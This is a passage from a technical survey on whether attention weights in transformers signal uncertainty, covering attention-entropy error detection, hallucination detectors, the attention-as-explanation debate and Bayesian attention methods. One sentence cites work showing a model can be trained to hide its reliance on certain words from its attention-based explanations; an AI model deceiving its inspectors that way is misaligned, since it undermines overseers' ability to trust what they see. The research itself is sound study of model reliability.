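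No published study appears to have made that comparison for trained heads in a task with uncertain sources, but the existing tasks would allow it. One could train transformers on sequences with an unknown lag, then compare the last layer's weights on many new sequences with the posterior over lags and with the true source. Short sequences would matter most, since in long ones the posterior is nearly always close to 0 or 1. Varying the length would distinguish posterior weights from those given by the constructed formula, which depend on the proportion of evidence but not its amount.

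Such a test would need to examine heads together as well as individually, because two heads that each put all their weight on a different position could produce the right average even though neither is calibrated. It would also need to replace a head's weights with the exact posterior. If the predictions stayed as good, the network could use such weights. If they got worse, the later layers must rely on weights with some other meaning, as they do when large values offset flat weights in the denoising task.

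## Whether attention entropy predicts errors

Outside artificial tasks, researchers rarely know which position was the true source for a query, so they cannot check a head's weights against it. They can instead test the weaker claim that a model's wrong answers come with higher attention entropy than its right ones, which should hold if spread-out weights mean that the model is unsure where to find what it needs. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that entropy and related features help separate right answers from wrong ones in language models, but they disagree about whether errors go with spread-out or concentrated attention. Few tested whether attention adds anything to the model's output confidence. The most careful test of this, on small image classifiers, found no gain from entropy, though it could have missed a moderate one.

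### Comparing predictions of equal confidence

A hard question may both spread out a model's attention and lower its confidence. Attention entropy would then go with errors without adding any information. Suppose a model makes 200 calibrated predictions, half with a confidence of 0.9 and half with 0.6, and its attention is usually more spread out when it is less confident. The table gives the number of right answers:

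| | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.6 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low attention entropy | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 84 of 100 |
| High attention entropy | 18 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 66 of 100 |

Low-entropy answers are right 84% of the time and high-entropy answers only 66%. But at each level of confidence, accuracy is the same for both groups, so entropy doesn't help predict errors once the confidence is known.

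Studies of error detection usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, the entropy has an AUROC of 0.62 and the confidence 0.70. An AUROC above 0.5 therefore doesn't show that attention entropy adds anything to the confidence. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so a high value doesn't mean they are calibrated.

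To test for added information, let $T$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, $c$ the model's confidence and $R$ a measurement of its attention. The question is whether, for some values of $c$ and $R$,

$$P(T=1\mid c,R)\neq P(T=1\mid c)$$

One can train one predictor of correctness on $c$ alone and another on both $c$ and $R$, then compare their NLL on new examples. If both predictors were ideal, the difference would be the conditional mutual information $I(T;R\mid c)$, the information $R$ gives about $T$ once $c$ is known. This conditional information is zero in the table.

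### An audit of attention over layers

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this test on image classifiers in *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers*. They audited attention over a network's earlier layers, not over tokens. Each layer of a standard transformer adds its output to a running sum. Attention Residuals, a 2026 design, replaces this fixed sum with attention over the earlier representations, so the weights depend on the input and sum to one. They measured the entropy of these "routing" weights at each layer as a fraction of its maximum, and averaged it over the tokens. This gave each image a profile of 8 to 23 entropies, depending on the network.

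The study trained two kinds of network, each with two versions of Attention Residuals, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small images in 10 and 100 classes. Three random seeds for each combination gave 24 runs. For each run, the study sorted 10,000 test images into 15 bins by confidence. Within each bin, it compared accuracy on the third of images with the lowest average entropy and the third with the highest, and it recorded the largest gap. To estimate how large a gap chance would produce, it shuffled the entropies among images in the same bin 5,000 times.

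Six single runs of a larger network brought the number of tests to 30. One run had a gap of 34.5 percentage points and a p-value of 0.038, but the same set-up with two other seeds had p-values of 0.477 and 0.699. Another run had a p-value of 0.049, but the other two seeds had p-values of 0.927 and 0.747. About 1.5 of 30 tests would fall below 0.05 by chance, and none came close to 0.0017, the threshold corrected for the number of tests.

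Liang and colleagues then trained small models to predict whether each classification was right. The model given the confidence and the entropy profile had an NLL 0.0003 nats lower than one given the confidence and a randomly chosen image's profile, but 0.0013 nats higher than one given the confidence alone. The 95% intervals for both differences excluded zero.

The two comparisons differ because shuffling also breaks the link between a profile and the image's confidence. A real profile can beat a shuffled one just by repeating information already in the confidence. With only the shuffled control, routing entropy would have appeared to help predict errors.

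Small choices in the analysis also affected the result. An earlier version of the predictor, on 23 runs, favoured the entropy profile by 0.0199 nats, with an interval that included zero. That version scaled its inputs using all the examples, including the test examples, and shuffled profiles across data splits. After these and other problems were fixed, the same runs favoured confidence alone by 0.0013 nats.

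### How much the audit could have missed

A predictor that receives the entropy can lose even if the entropy is informative, because it is harder to fit. Let $e_c$ and $e_{c,R}$ be the amounts by which the two fitted predictors fall short of the ideal ones. Then

$$\mathrm{NLL}(c)-\mathrm{NLL}(c,R)=I(T;R\mid c)+e_c-e_{c,R}$$

and a negative difference is compatible with a positive $I(T;R\mid c)$. Liang and colleagues therefore replaced the real outcomes with simulated ones that depended on the entropy profile by a known amount, and measured how much of this effect their predictor recovered:

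| Network and data | Effect of 0.005 nats | Effect of 0.010 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 32% | 59% |
| Swin-Tiny, CIFAR-100 | 26% | 52% |
| DeiT-Small, CIFAR-10 | 6% | 33% |
| DeiT-Small, CIFAR-100 | −11% | 24% |

In the last row, the predictor did worse than confidence alone on the smaller effect, even though the entropy was informative by construction. An effect of 0.010 nats is not trivial. If predictions at some confidence are right 80% of the time, an effect of this size would arise if the half with lower entropy were right 85.6% of the time and the other half 74.4%. The test with confidence bins detected such an effect, at the corrected threshold, in 18.5% to 85% of simulated runs.

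The audit therefore doesn't show that routing entropy is uninformative. When the predictor receives all the class scores instead of just the top confidence, the result is inconclusive because the interval for the difference includes zero. A redesigned predictor recovered only 8% and 23% of a 0.010-nat effect on the two CIFAR-100 settings. Both were below the 25% that the team had required in advance, so they never ran it on real outcomes. They also tested only entropies, and the full set of weights might contain more information. The networks were small and underconfident, and were trained with an extra loss term to improve calibration. Results could differ for large language models and for attention over tokens.

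### Entropy over tokens in language models

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, measured attention over tokens in five language models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Their method, HeadEntropy, starts from the Rényi entropy of order 2:

$$H_2(\alpha)=-\ln\sum_j\alpha_j^2$$

The Rényi entropy of order 2 has the same minimum and maximum as ordinary attention entropy. For weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, it is 0.67 nats, compared with 0.83 for the ordinary entropy.

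Ostmeier and colleagues chose this version because of its link to training. At temperature 1, the weight of key $j$ changes with its score at the rate $\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)$. Summed over the keys, these rates equal $1-\sum_j\alpha_j^2$, or $1-e^{-H_2}$, which is 0.49 in the example. If the sum is high, the head's weights would move easily if training continued. They conjecture that such a head has not finished learning how to handle its input, so an answer that relies on it is more likely to be wrong. On this interpretation, high entropy reflects unfinished learning, whereas in the mixture model it reflects uncertainty about which source applies.

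They tested the conjecture on five checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small language model, using 1,000 trivia questions. Between checkpoints, the measure fell by 0.0035 more on the 10% of questions whose correct answer gained the most probability than on the middle 80%. The difference is highly significant but small, and the measure does not account for how strongly training acts on each head.

To score an answer, HeadEntropy averages the measure over tokens and then over all heads. The untrained average needs no labelled examples. The datasets covered trivia, questions that require combining several passages, medical multiple choice, fact checking and mathematics. The AUROC, averaged over datasets, was:

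| Score | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadEntropy | 0.821 | 0.733 | 0.536 | 0.741 |
| Attention to the preceding tokens (LLM-Check) | 0.743 | 0.740 | 0.501 | 0.688 |
| Certainty the model states in words | 0.762 | 0.645 | 0.543 | 0.654 |
| Entropy of next-token probabilities | 0.628 | 0.706 | 0.723 | 0.642 |

HeadEntropy was the best untrained score on all three Qwen models but close to chance on Llama, where the entropy of the next-token probabilities was the only informative score. Ostmeier and colleagues do not establish why. The Qwen and Gemma models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the Llama model did not. Longer reasoning gives each answer token more positions to attend to, so part of the signal could come from the length of the reasoning, which the study did not control for.

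They also trained a logistic regression on the entropy of each head, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. On new questions from the dataset it was trained on, it reached an average AUROC of 0.867, about the same as a regression on the model's hidden states, the vectors passed from layer to layer (0.868). On a different dataset it did no better than the plain average of the entropies, which needs no training. For Llama on trivia questions the regression reached 0.879, so the entropies of some heads are informative there even though the plain average is not.

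Ostmeier and colleagues compared HeadEntropy with output confidence, but they did not combine it with next-token entropy or compare answers of equal confidence. On the Qwen models, HeadEntropy ranked answers much better than next-token entropy averaged over tokens, which is indirect evidence that it adds information. If it contained no information beyond next-token entropy, it could not rank answers better than the best possible use of that entropy. But an average over tokens is a crude summary of a model's output, and a better summary might close the gap.

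### Other detectors that use attention

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, came closer to testing what attention adds. They noticed that in certain heads the weight on the preceding token drops when a model makes something up. When Llama-3.1-8B had to say what Henry VIII holds in a portrait, it answered with a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger, and one head's weight on the preceding token fell sharply at "falcon". Their method, RAUQ, picks the head in each layer with the highest average weight on the preceding token and computes a running confidence:

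$$c_i=\lambda\,p_i+(1-\lambda)\,a_i\,c_{i-1}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote, $a_i$ is the head's weight on the preceding token, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

The paper measures how much average answer quality improves when the most uncertain answers are discarded, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the best possible. Over 12 datasets, RAUQ scored 0.413 on Llama-3.1-8B. Removing $a_i$ from the formula lowered this to 0.330, and a score built only from the selected heads' weights reached 0.144. Attention therefore added information to this particular summary of the output, though a predictor fitted to the output alone might have done better than the formula without $a_i$. For instruction-tuned models, the paper sets $\lambda$ to 0.9, so the score depends mostly on the output. Replacing the attention weights with scores from a different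 method of tracing influence lowered performance by only 0.4% on average, so the signal is not specific to attention weights. RAUQ also uses the weight on one position, which can drop either because a head's attention spreads out or because the head attends firmly to another position.

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) associates made-up answers with a shift from attention spread over the input to attention concentrated on a few tokens. They measured the average weight each token receives from later tokens, kept the few highest values in each head, and trained a logistic regression on them. On seven datasets and four models, this detector beat other attention-based detectors in most cases. All the baselines used attention, so the comparison doesn't show whether the detector adds anything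 to output confidence.

Several detectors with different mathematics rely on the average attention weight a token receives. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) treats the weights as a graph and uses the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from it. In language models each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the matrix is triangular and its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Each entry equals the average weight a token receives minus the weight it gives itself. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) combines the average weight a token receives with the entropy of the weights it receives and of the weights it gives.

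*Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) instead trains a second network on the attention weights. This network detected made-up words better than methods based on next-token probabilities, both in answers to questions about documents and in summaries. As with HeadEntropy, this is only indirect evidence that attention weights contain information that next-token probabilities lack.

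Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, added an attention measure to output confidence in three models that answer questions about images after writing out their reasoning. The output measure, next-token entropy averaged over the whole response, was higher for wrong answers in all nine combinations of model and dataset, whereas entropy over the final answer alone was unreliable. The attention measure, the total weight on the image, declined as the models wrote, and the weight on the regions needed for the answer fell by 53% to 91%.

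Adding attention to the image often worsened predictors of correctness that were fitted on one dataset and tested on another, because its meaning depended on the task. On expert-level science questions, confident answers with little attention to the image were unusually likely to be wrong for two of the three models. This was not so on mathematics questions, possibly because a model can read a diagram once and then calculate. A rule that rejected confident answers with the least attention to the image helped in 6 of 18 transfers between datasets and hurt in the other 12.

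The studies measure different things and treat output confidence differently:

| Study | Attention measure | Pattern that goes with errors | Role of output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostmeier and colleagues | Entropy per head | Spread-out | Competing score |
| Vazhentsev and colleagues | Weight on the preceding token | Low weight | Combined with attention, which helped |
| Binkowski and colleagues | Weight that tokens receive | Concentrated | Absent |
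| Raghu and Pandev | Weight on the image | Depends on the task | Combined with attention, which often hurt |

A test on hidden states suggests that attention entropy may add only modestly to error prediction based on a model's output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the information available from the output into one strong predictor, then added the hidden states. This raised the AUROC by about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple choice. Hidden states can detect errors well by themselves, but most of their predictive information was already in the output.

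### Why entropy and uncertainty come apart

Spread-out attention can reasonably be read as doubt when a head looks up one item, such as the noun a verb must agree with, but this reading fails for other heads and other tasks. *When Context Misleads* (2026) describes psycholinguistic research that compares attention with how people retrieve words from memory, in which spread-out attention can indicate that several candidates are competing.

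The two kinds of entropy are only weakly related in practice. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the attention entropy at one middle layer of a model with the entropy of its next-token probabilities, for 97,995 tokens of its reasoning. The correlation was −0.19, so attention tended to be slightly more spread out where the model was more certain of the next token. They point out that an uncertain step may depend on a few premises, while a predictable one may draw on many pieces of evidence. However, they averaged the heads' weights before computing the entropy, which can make attention look more spread out than it is in any single head. For example, two heads that each put all their weight on a different token have zero entropy, but their average has an entropy of 0.69.

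A head may spread its attention over many tokens because they are all relevant. If five passages in a document all name Paris as the answer, a head that gives each a weight of 0.2 has an entropy of 1.61 nats, although the answer is not in doubt. Counting and summarising also require information from many places. In the trained networks that track hidden Markov models, a head's weights depended on the distance between tokens and not on whether their evidence agreed. *DeCoDrift* (Tabib, Bayzid and Rahman, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.967 between attention entropy and accuracy when an image-segmentation model received correct prompts, but this rests on only eight image slices. In the model's normal use, none of the measures had a significant correlation with accuracy across slices.

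Attention can have low entropy and still favor the wrong token, because low entropy means only that one key scored well above the others. In the mixture-model example, the query $(20,10)$ puts a weight of 0.99995 on one key even though it is very far from all the keys.

**Context length.** The maximum entropy grows with the number of tokens, from 2.30 nats for 10 to 6.91 for 1,000, so a model may seem less certain because its prompt is longer. Dividing by the maximum, as Li and colleagues did, removes this growth but makes the result depend on how many tokens get no weight. A head that spreads its weight evenly over 10 tokens has a normalised entropy of 1 if the context contains only those 10, and 0.33 if it contains 1,000. The measure behind HeadEntropy changes less with length because it can't exceed 1, but for equal weights it still rises from 0.9 at 10 tokens to 0.999 at 1,000.

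An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the attention weight while contributing little information. It is often the first token of the text. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token receives the largest weight in 98% of heads in some widely used language models. Sinks often have short value vectors, so the weight on them barely changes the head's output.

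If we add a sink with a value of zero to the three-key example and it takes a weight of 0.9, the other keys keep their relative shares but fall to 0.067, 0.024 and 0.009. The entropy drops from 0.83 to 0.41, or to 0.06 if the sink takes 0.99, but the weights give no more evidence about which of the three keys is the source. The head may put most of its weight on the sink, which adds nothing to the output, because none of the keys is relevant, much as SuperGlue's dustbin absorbs points without a match. Low entropy would then indicate that there was no match, rather than a confident one.

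As *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes, entropy falls close to zero whichever position absorbs the weight, so excluding the first token may not be enough. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) sets the weight on the first token to zero, then selects the heads with the lowest entropy as the most informative.

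Sinks may also explain why high entropy indicates errors in some detectors and low entropy does in others. Binkowski and colleagues found that their detector relied mostly on tokens that combine a large weight with a long value vector, which change the output. Entropy computed from the weights alone can't distinguish these tokens from harmless sinks.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

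Researchers debated what attention weights reveal before they used them to detect errors. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that read text with a recurrent layer and then combine the words with a single attention layer. The weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of each word's importance. For many inputs, Jain and Wallace could also find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They concluded that attention weights do not generally explain a model's predictions.

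Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights for one input at a time while leaving the rest of the network fixed, so a trained model would not produce the altered weights. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. When they trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights, a simpler model that applied these weights to its words performed worse than one that applied the original weights. On some datasets, however, equal weights worked about as well as learned ones, so attention explained little there.

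*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner et al., 2020) shows that different attention weights can produce the same head output. For fixed value vectors, the output gives one equation in the weights for each component of those vectors, and the weights must also sum to one. With 1,000 tokens and value vectors of length 64, there are 65 equations for 1,000 unknown weights, so the weights can change in at least 935 independent directions without affecting the output. Softmax weights are all positive, so small enough changes in these directions still give valid weights.

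Attention weights with different entropies can produce the same output. Suppose a head attends to three keys with values 2, 1 and 0. Weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 have an entropy of 0.83 nats and give an output of 1.575. Weights of 0.7875, 0 and 0.2125 have an entropy of 0.52 nats and give the same output. Everything the network does after this head would be the same in both cases, including its confidence in the final answer.

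This doesn't make trained weights arbitrary. For a given network and input, the queries and keys determine them completely, and the head could not produce most of the alternatives. Entropy can therefore still correlate with errors, as the detectors show. But because weights with different entropies can have the same effect on the output, the correlation must come from how training shapes the queries and keys together with the rest of the network.

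Later work has mostly looked at weights together with values. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of the transformed vector it applies to. They found that the special tokens that receive much of the weight in BERT, an early transformer language model, contribute little to its output. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020), Pruthi and colleagues showed that one can train a model to put very little weight on certain words while still using them for its predictions. Binkowski and colleagues' finding about long value vectors fits this approach, but no published study appears to have tested whether, at equal confidence, entropy corrected for the values predicts errors better than entropy computed from the weights alone.

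## Treating attention weights as random variables

An ordinary attention head computes one set of weights for each query, even when quite different weights would work almost as well. Several methods instead have the network produce a distribution over possible weights, sample from it, and use the spread of the resulting predictions to measure uncertainty. These methods usually raise accuracy a little and often lower the ECE. But much of the benefit seems to come from training with noise or from averaging noisy predictions, and in direct comparisons, temperature scaling lowered the ECE far more.

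### A weight of one half and a distribution over weights

A weight of 0.5, read as a probability, means that the key is the source half the time. A distribution over the weight also describes how much to trust the 0.5. A distribution with a mean of 0.5 could be narrow, like an estimate of a coin's bias after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, or it could spread from 0 to 1, like an estimate before the first toss.

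In the three-key example, the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With values of 1, 0 and 0, the head's output equals its first weight. Suppose two models draw their weights from Dirichlet distributions, a standard family for random non-negative numbers that sum to one, and both distributions have the weights above as their mean. In each model, the variance of the output is $0.665\times0.335/(c+1)$, where the concentration $c$ sets how tightly the draws cluster around the mean.

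| Weights | Average output | Standard deviation of the output | Average after a layer that squares the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.665 | 0 | 0.443 |
| Dirichlet, $c=100$ | 0.665 | 0.047 | 0.445 |
| Dirichlet, $c=2$ | 0.665 | 0.272 | 0.517 |
| All on one key in each draw | 0.665 | 0.472 | 0.665 |

The last row is the mixture model, in which one key is the source. Its spread is the largest possible for these averages, and the averages determine it. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018) object to this dependence in *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction*. If a weight can only be 0 or 1 and has an average of $\mu$, its variance is $\mu(1-\mu)$, which is largest at $\mu = 0.5$, so the model cannot express confidence that a key deserves exactly half the weight.

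Researchers can check a distribution over weights only through its effect on the final predictions.

One could also treat the network's parameters as random variables. These are learned in training and stay the same for every input. Bayesian inference over parameters starts from a prior distribution and narrows it as training data accumulate. *Pathologies in priors and inference for Bayesian transformers* (2021) found that this gave no improvement over ordinary training, and proposed inference over the attention weights with a Dirichlet distribution instead. But a network computes new attention weights for every input, so more training data do not automatically narrow a distribution over them.

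### Averaging over hidden sources

Exact inference in the mixture model averages predictions, whereas an ordinary head averages values. In *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2018) measured how this difference affects performance in translation and in answering questions about images. Their networks have a single attention layer, so exact averaging is possible. Exact training maximises $\ln\sum_j p_jf_j$, where $p_j$ is the weight on source $j$ and $f_j$ is the probability that the model gives the right word if $j$ is the source.

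Exact averaging requires a separate prediction for every position. Hard attention, an older method, avoids this by drawing one source at random. In effect it maximises $\sum_j p_j\ln f_j$, which is never larger than the exact log probability. Suppose the correct word has probability 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5 under the three sources in the example. The exact log probability is then $\ln 0.307=-1.18$, while hard attention's objective is $-1.65$.

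Variational attention narrows this gap with a second network, which sees the right answer during training and proposes its own weights $q_j$:

$$\ln\sum_j p_jf_j\;\ge\;\sum_j q_j\ln f_j-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The two sides are equal if $q$ is the posterior after seeing the word. In the example, this posterior is 0.216, 0.637 and 0.146. The second source was unlikely at first, but it predicted the word best. At test time the word is unknown, so the model uses $p$ instead.

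The table gives results on a small German–English dataset and on image questions, along with the entropy of the translation models' weights. Perplexity is the exponential of the NLL per token, so lower is better.

| Training method | Perplexity | BLEU | NLL on image questions | Entropy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (soft) attention | 7.17 | 32.77 | 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Exact average over sources | 6.34 | 33.29 | 1.69 | 0.82 |
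| Hard attention | 7.37 | 31.40 | 1.78 | 0.05 |
| Variational attention | 6.08 | 33.68 | 1.69 | 0.54 |
| Variational attention, Dirichlet | 7.58 | 30.05 | Not tested | 2.02 |

Variational attention lowered the translation NLL by about 0.16 nats per token compared with soft attention. It also beat exact averaging, perhaps because the second network takes the whole target sentence as input and so gives a better training signal. On image questions, it improved the NLL but lowered the standard accuracy score from 58.93 to 58.44. Deng and colleagues did not report ECE, so their results do not separate better calibration from better predictions.

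The entropies show how much the weights depend on the training objective. If every target word had a single source position, each position would have one correct probability given the sentence and the preceding words, and at most one of these models could have learned those probabilities.

Variational inference underfits in the Dirichlet version, in which each draw mixes several positions. From a random start, training drove the weights towards the uniform distribution. The team therefore started from a partly trained model, but the weights remained more spread out than those of soft attention. They suspect that the KL term is easier to make small near the centre of the set of possible weights.

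Deng and colleagues doubted that their approach would scale to transformers, which at the time used the equivalent of 150 attention queries per translated word. With 10 possible sources for each query, exact averaging would have to cover $10^{150}$ combinations.

### Noise that depends on the input

Heo and colleagues modeled the uncertainty of an attention weight separately from its size. They modified RETAIN, a recurrent network that predicts medical risks from health records. RETAIN gives each time step a softmax weight and each feature a weight between $-1$ and 1, so the feature weights are not probabilities. The modified network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each score, adds Gaussian noise with that standard deviation to the mean, and converts the noisy scores to weights. It then averages the predictions over many draws.

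For one intensive-care patient, the model gave large weights with low variance to two clear warning signs, the start of mechanical ventilation and a drop from 15 to 10 in a measure of consciousness. It also gave weight to a heart rate just below the normal range, but with high variance.

The training objective is variational in form, but Heo and colleagues set the approximate posterior over the scores equal to the model's own distribution, so the KL term for attention is zero. The remaining objective is the average log probability of the right label over the draws, as in hard attention, with a penalty on large parameters. For a single input, this average cannot exceed the log probability under the best single set of attention weights, so the objective gives no incentive for spread in itself.

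The team tested the method on six prediction tasks, such as death in intensive care and the onset of sepsis. Averaged over the tasks, the ECE was:

| Attention | ECE |
|---|---|
| Hard attention | 6.85% |
| Ordinary attention | 4.73% |
| Noise of the same size for every input | 3.79% |
| Noise that depends on the input | 3.14% |

ECE does measure calibration, and input-dependent noise beat fixed noise on all six tasks. But fixed noise produced more than half of the improvement over ordinary attention. The noisy models also averaged over dropout masks, whereas the team describes using Monte Carlo dropout with the ordinary model only in a later test, where models could answer "I don't know".

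The datasets were small. Four of the tasks had 4,000 records, with 400 used for testing in each of five random splits. With 400 predictions, a perfectly calibrated model that always reported a confidence of 0.9 would have an average ECE of about 1.2% by chance, and one whose predictions were spread over many bins would have a higher ECE.

Heo and colleagues also compared the attention weights with clinicians' judgments of which variables mattered for a small sample of patients. The noisy model selected 87% of the variables they marked and left out 82% of the others, compared with 75% and 68% for ordinary attention. This tests whether the larger weights fall on the right variables, but not whether a weight of 0.7 is right 70% of the time.

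### Bayesian attention modules, step by step

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Attention Modules*, wanted random weights that could replace the softmax in any network and train by ordinary gradient descent. Their method has six steps:

1. Compute the scores $s_j$ from the query and keys as usual.
2. For each key, draw a random number $\epsilon_j$ between 0 and 1 and turn it into a positive number that follows a Weibull distribution, $S_j=e^{s_j}\,\dfrac{(-\ln(1-\epsilon_j))^{1/k}}{\Gamma(1+1/k)}$. The average of $S_j$ is $e^{s_j}$. The researcher chooses $k$, and larger values give less noise. A lognormal variable can replace the Weibull.
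3. Divide each $S_j$ by their sum to get weights that sum to one, and average the values with them. The scores in later layers then depend on the draws in earlier ones.
4. Build a prior for each $S_j$ from the keys alone. A small network turns the keys into positive numbers $\alpha_j$ that set the shape of a gamma distribution with a fixed rate $\beta$. The prior represents how important each key is before the query arrives.
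5. Train on a variational bound, the log probability of the right answer minus the KL divergence between the Weibull distributions and the prior. Each training step needs only one draw, and the KL term starts with a small weight that grows to one.
6. At test time, replace each $S_j$ by its average to get a prediction. To measure uncertainty, draw several sets of weights and compare the predictions.

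With scores of 2, 1 and 0, $k=10$, and random numbers of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the second step gives 7.01, 2.83 and 1.14. The resulting weights are 0.638, 0.258 and 0.104, which are close to the softmax weights.

Gradients can pass through the draw because $S_j$ is a smooth function of the score once $\epsilon_j$ is fixed. The KL term applies to the unnormalised $S_j$ because the normalised weights often have no closed-form density. Training often broke down when the team estimated this term entirely from samples instead of mostly by formula.

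In the sixth step, the average of $S_j$ is $e^{s_j}$, so the weights for a point prediction are exactly the softmax weights. The network that makes the prediction is therefore an ordinary softmax network trained with noise.

### How much the weights vary in practice

The ratio of the standard deviation of $S_j$ to its average depends only on $k$. The table shows the approximate standard deviation that this ratio implies for the weight of 0.665 in the example.

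| $k$ | Relative noise in each $S_j$ | Standard deviation of the first weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 0.065 |
| 10 | 12% | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.13% | 0.0004 |

Fan and colleagues used $k=5$ for translation and $k=1{,}000$ for answering questions about images. When they adapted a pretrained language model to ten tasks, $k$ ranged from 5 to 2,000. In several of their experiments, $k$ was so large that the weights were practically fixed.

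At such settings, the KL term still affects the scores. The part of it that depends on $s_j$ is $-\alpha_js_j+\beta e^{s_j}$, which is smallest when $e^{s_j}$ equals the prior mean, $\alpha_j/\beta$. The KL term then acts as a penalty that pulls the scores towards an importance learned from the keys, so the method's benefits need not come from modelling uncertainty about the weights.

Fan and colleagues reported gains in accuracy on every kind of task they tested. The full method raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points over ordinary attention in classifying the nodes of three networks of linked documents. A version that adds noise but omits the KL term, and so uses no prior, achieved 40% to 80% of this gain. Each test set had 1,000 nodes, so one percentage point is ten nodes.

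The evidence on uncertainty comes from questions about images, where the team measured "patch accuracy versus patch uncertainty" (PAvPU). For each question, they drew several predictions and counted the model as certain if its top answer was significantly more probable than its second, by a t-test. PAvPU is the share of predictions that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain.

This test does not measure calibration, because it never compares a stated probability with how often the answer is correct. Suppose a model gives its top two answers average probabilities of 0.40 and 0.39. If both vary between draws with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference is far from significant with 20 draws but highly significant with 2,000. If they do not vary at all, the model counts as certain of an answer to which it gives a 40% chance.

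A model that is always certain has a PAvPU equal to its accuracy, so the excess over accuracy is more informative than the PAvPU alone:

| Data and attention | Accuracy | PAvPU | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary | 66.95 | 70.04 | 3.09 |
| Original images, Bayesian | 67.02 | 71.21 | 4.19 |
| Noisy images, ordinary | 61.25 | 65.34 | 4.09 |
| Noisy images, Bayesian | 62.89 | 66.75 | 3.86 |

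On noisy images, higher accuracy accounts for the whole improvement in PAvPU. On the original images the excess grew, but with $k=1{,}000$ this is unlikely to have come from variation in the attention weights. Both models also used dropout to produce the spread.

### Letting the spread vary

*Bayesian Attention Belief Networks* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) replaced the fixed $k$ with a separate $k$ for each query-key pair, equal to the exponentiated score plus a learned term computed from the input. Without the learned term, the example scores would give $k$ values of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and relative noise of 16%, 40% and 100%, so low-scoring keys would be the noisiest. Removing the learned terms lowered performance. To avoid numerical problems, the team drew the random numbers between 0.1 and 0.9. This cuts off the extremes, so the actual spread is smaller than the spread used in the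 KL term.

They measured ECE on three language tasks, using two pretrained models, BERT and RoBERTa. Each model trained on one dataset and then faced a second, less familiar one. Averaged over the six combinations of task and model, the ECE was:

| Attention | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.29% | 8.88% |
| Bayesian attention modules | 2.36% | 8.63% |
| Bayesian attention belief networks | 1.83% | 7.69% |

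The fixed-$k$ method hardly changed the average calibration. Belief networks improved calibration in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was RoBERTa on familiar sentence pairs, where the ECE rose from 1.93% to 2.62%. The team did not test temperature scaling or ensembles, and took most of the figures for ordinary attention from an earlier study by Desai and Durrett.

Higher accuracy explains part of the improvement in ECE on unfamiliar data. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so each point of accuracy gained lowers the ECE by a point when average confidence stays the same. In three of the six unfamiliar tests, the ECE fell by less than accuracy rose. With BERT on unfamiliar commonsense questions, for example, accuracy rose by 1.75 points and the ECE fell by 0.80, so BERT's average confidence went up if it was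 overconfident at every level.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the test on questions about images, with 20 draws per question. On the original images, PAvPU exceeded accuracy by 5.22 with ordinary attention and 5.29 with belief networks. On noisy images, the difference was 4.71 with ordinary attention and 6.03 with belief networks, a clearer gain than Fan and colleagues found.

*Transformer Uncertainty Estimation with Hierarchical Stochastic Attention* (2021) instead adds Gumbel noise to the scores before the softmax, so that at a low temperature each draw puts nearly all the weight on one key. The paper reports that settings with good uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data lowered accuracy on familiar data. To address this, the network first makes new keys from random mixtures of learned vectors and then draws attention weights over them, as *Uncertainty estimation for time series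 classification* (2024) explains.

### Adding randomness after training

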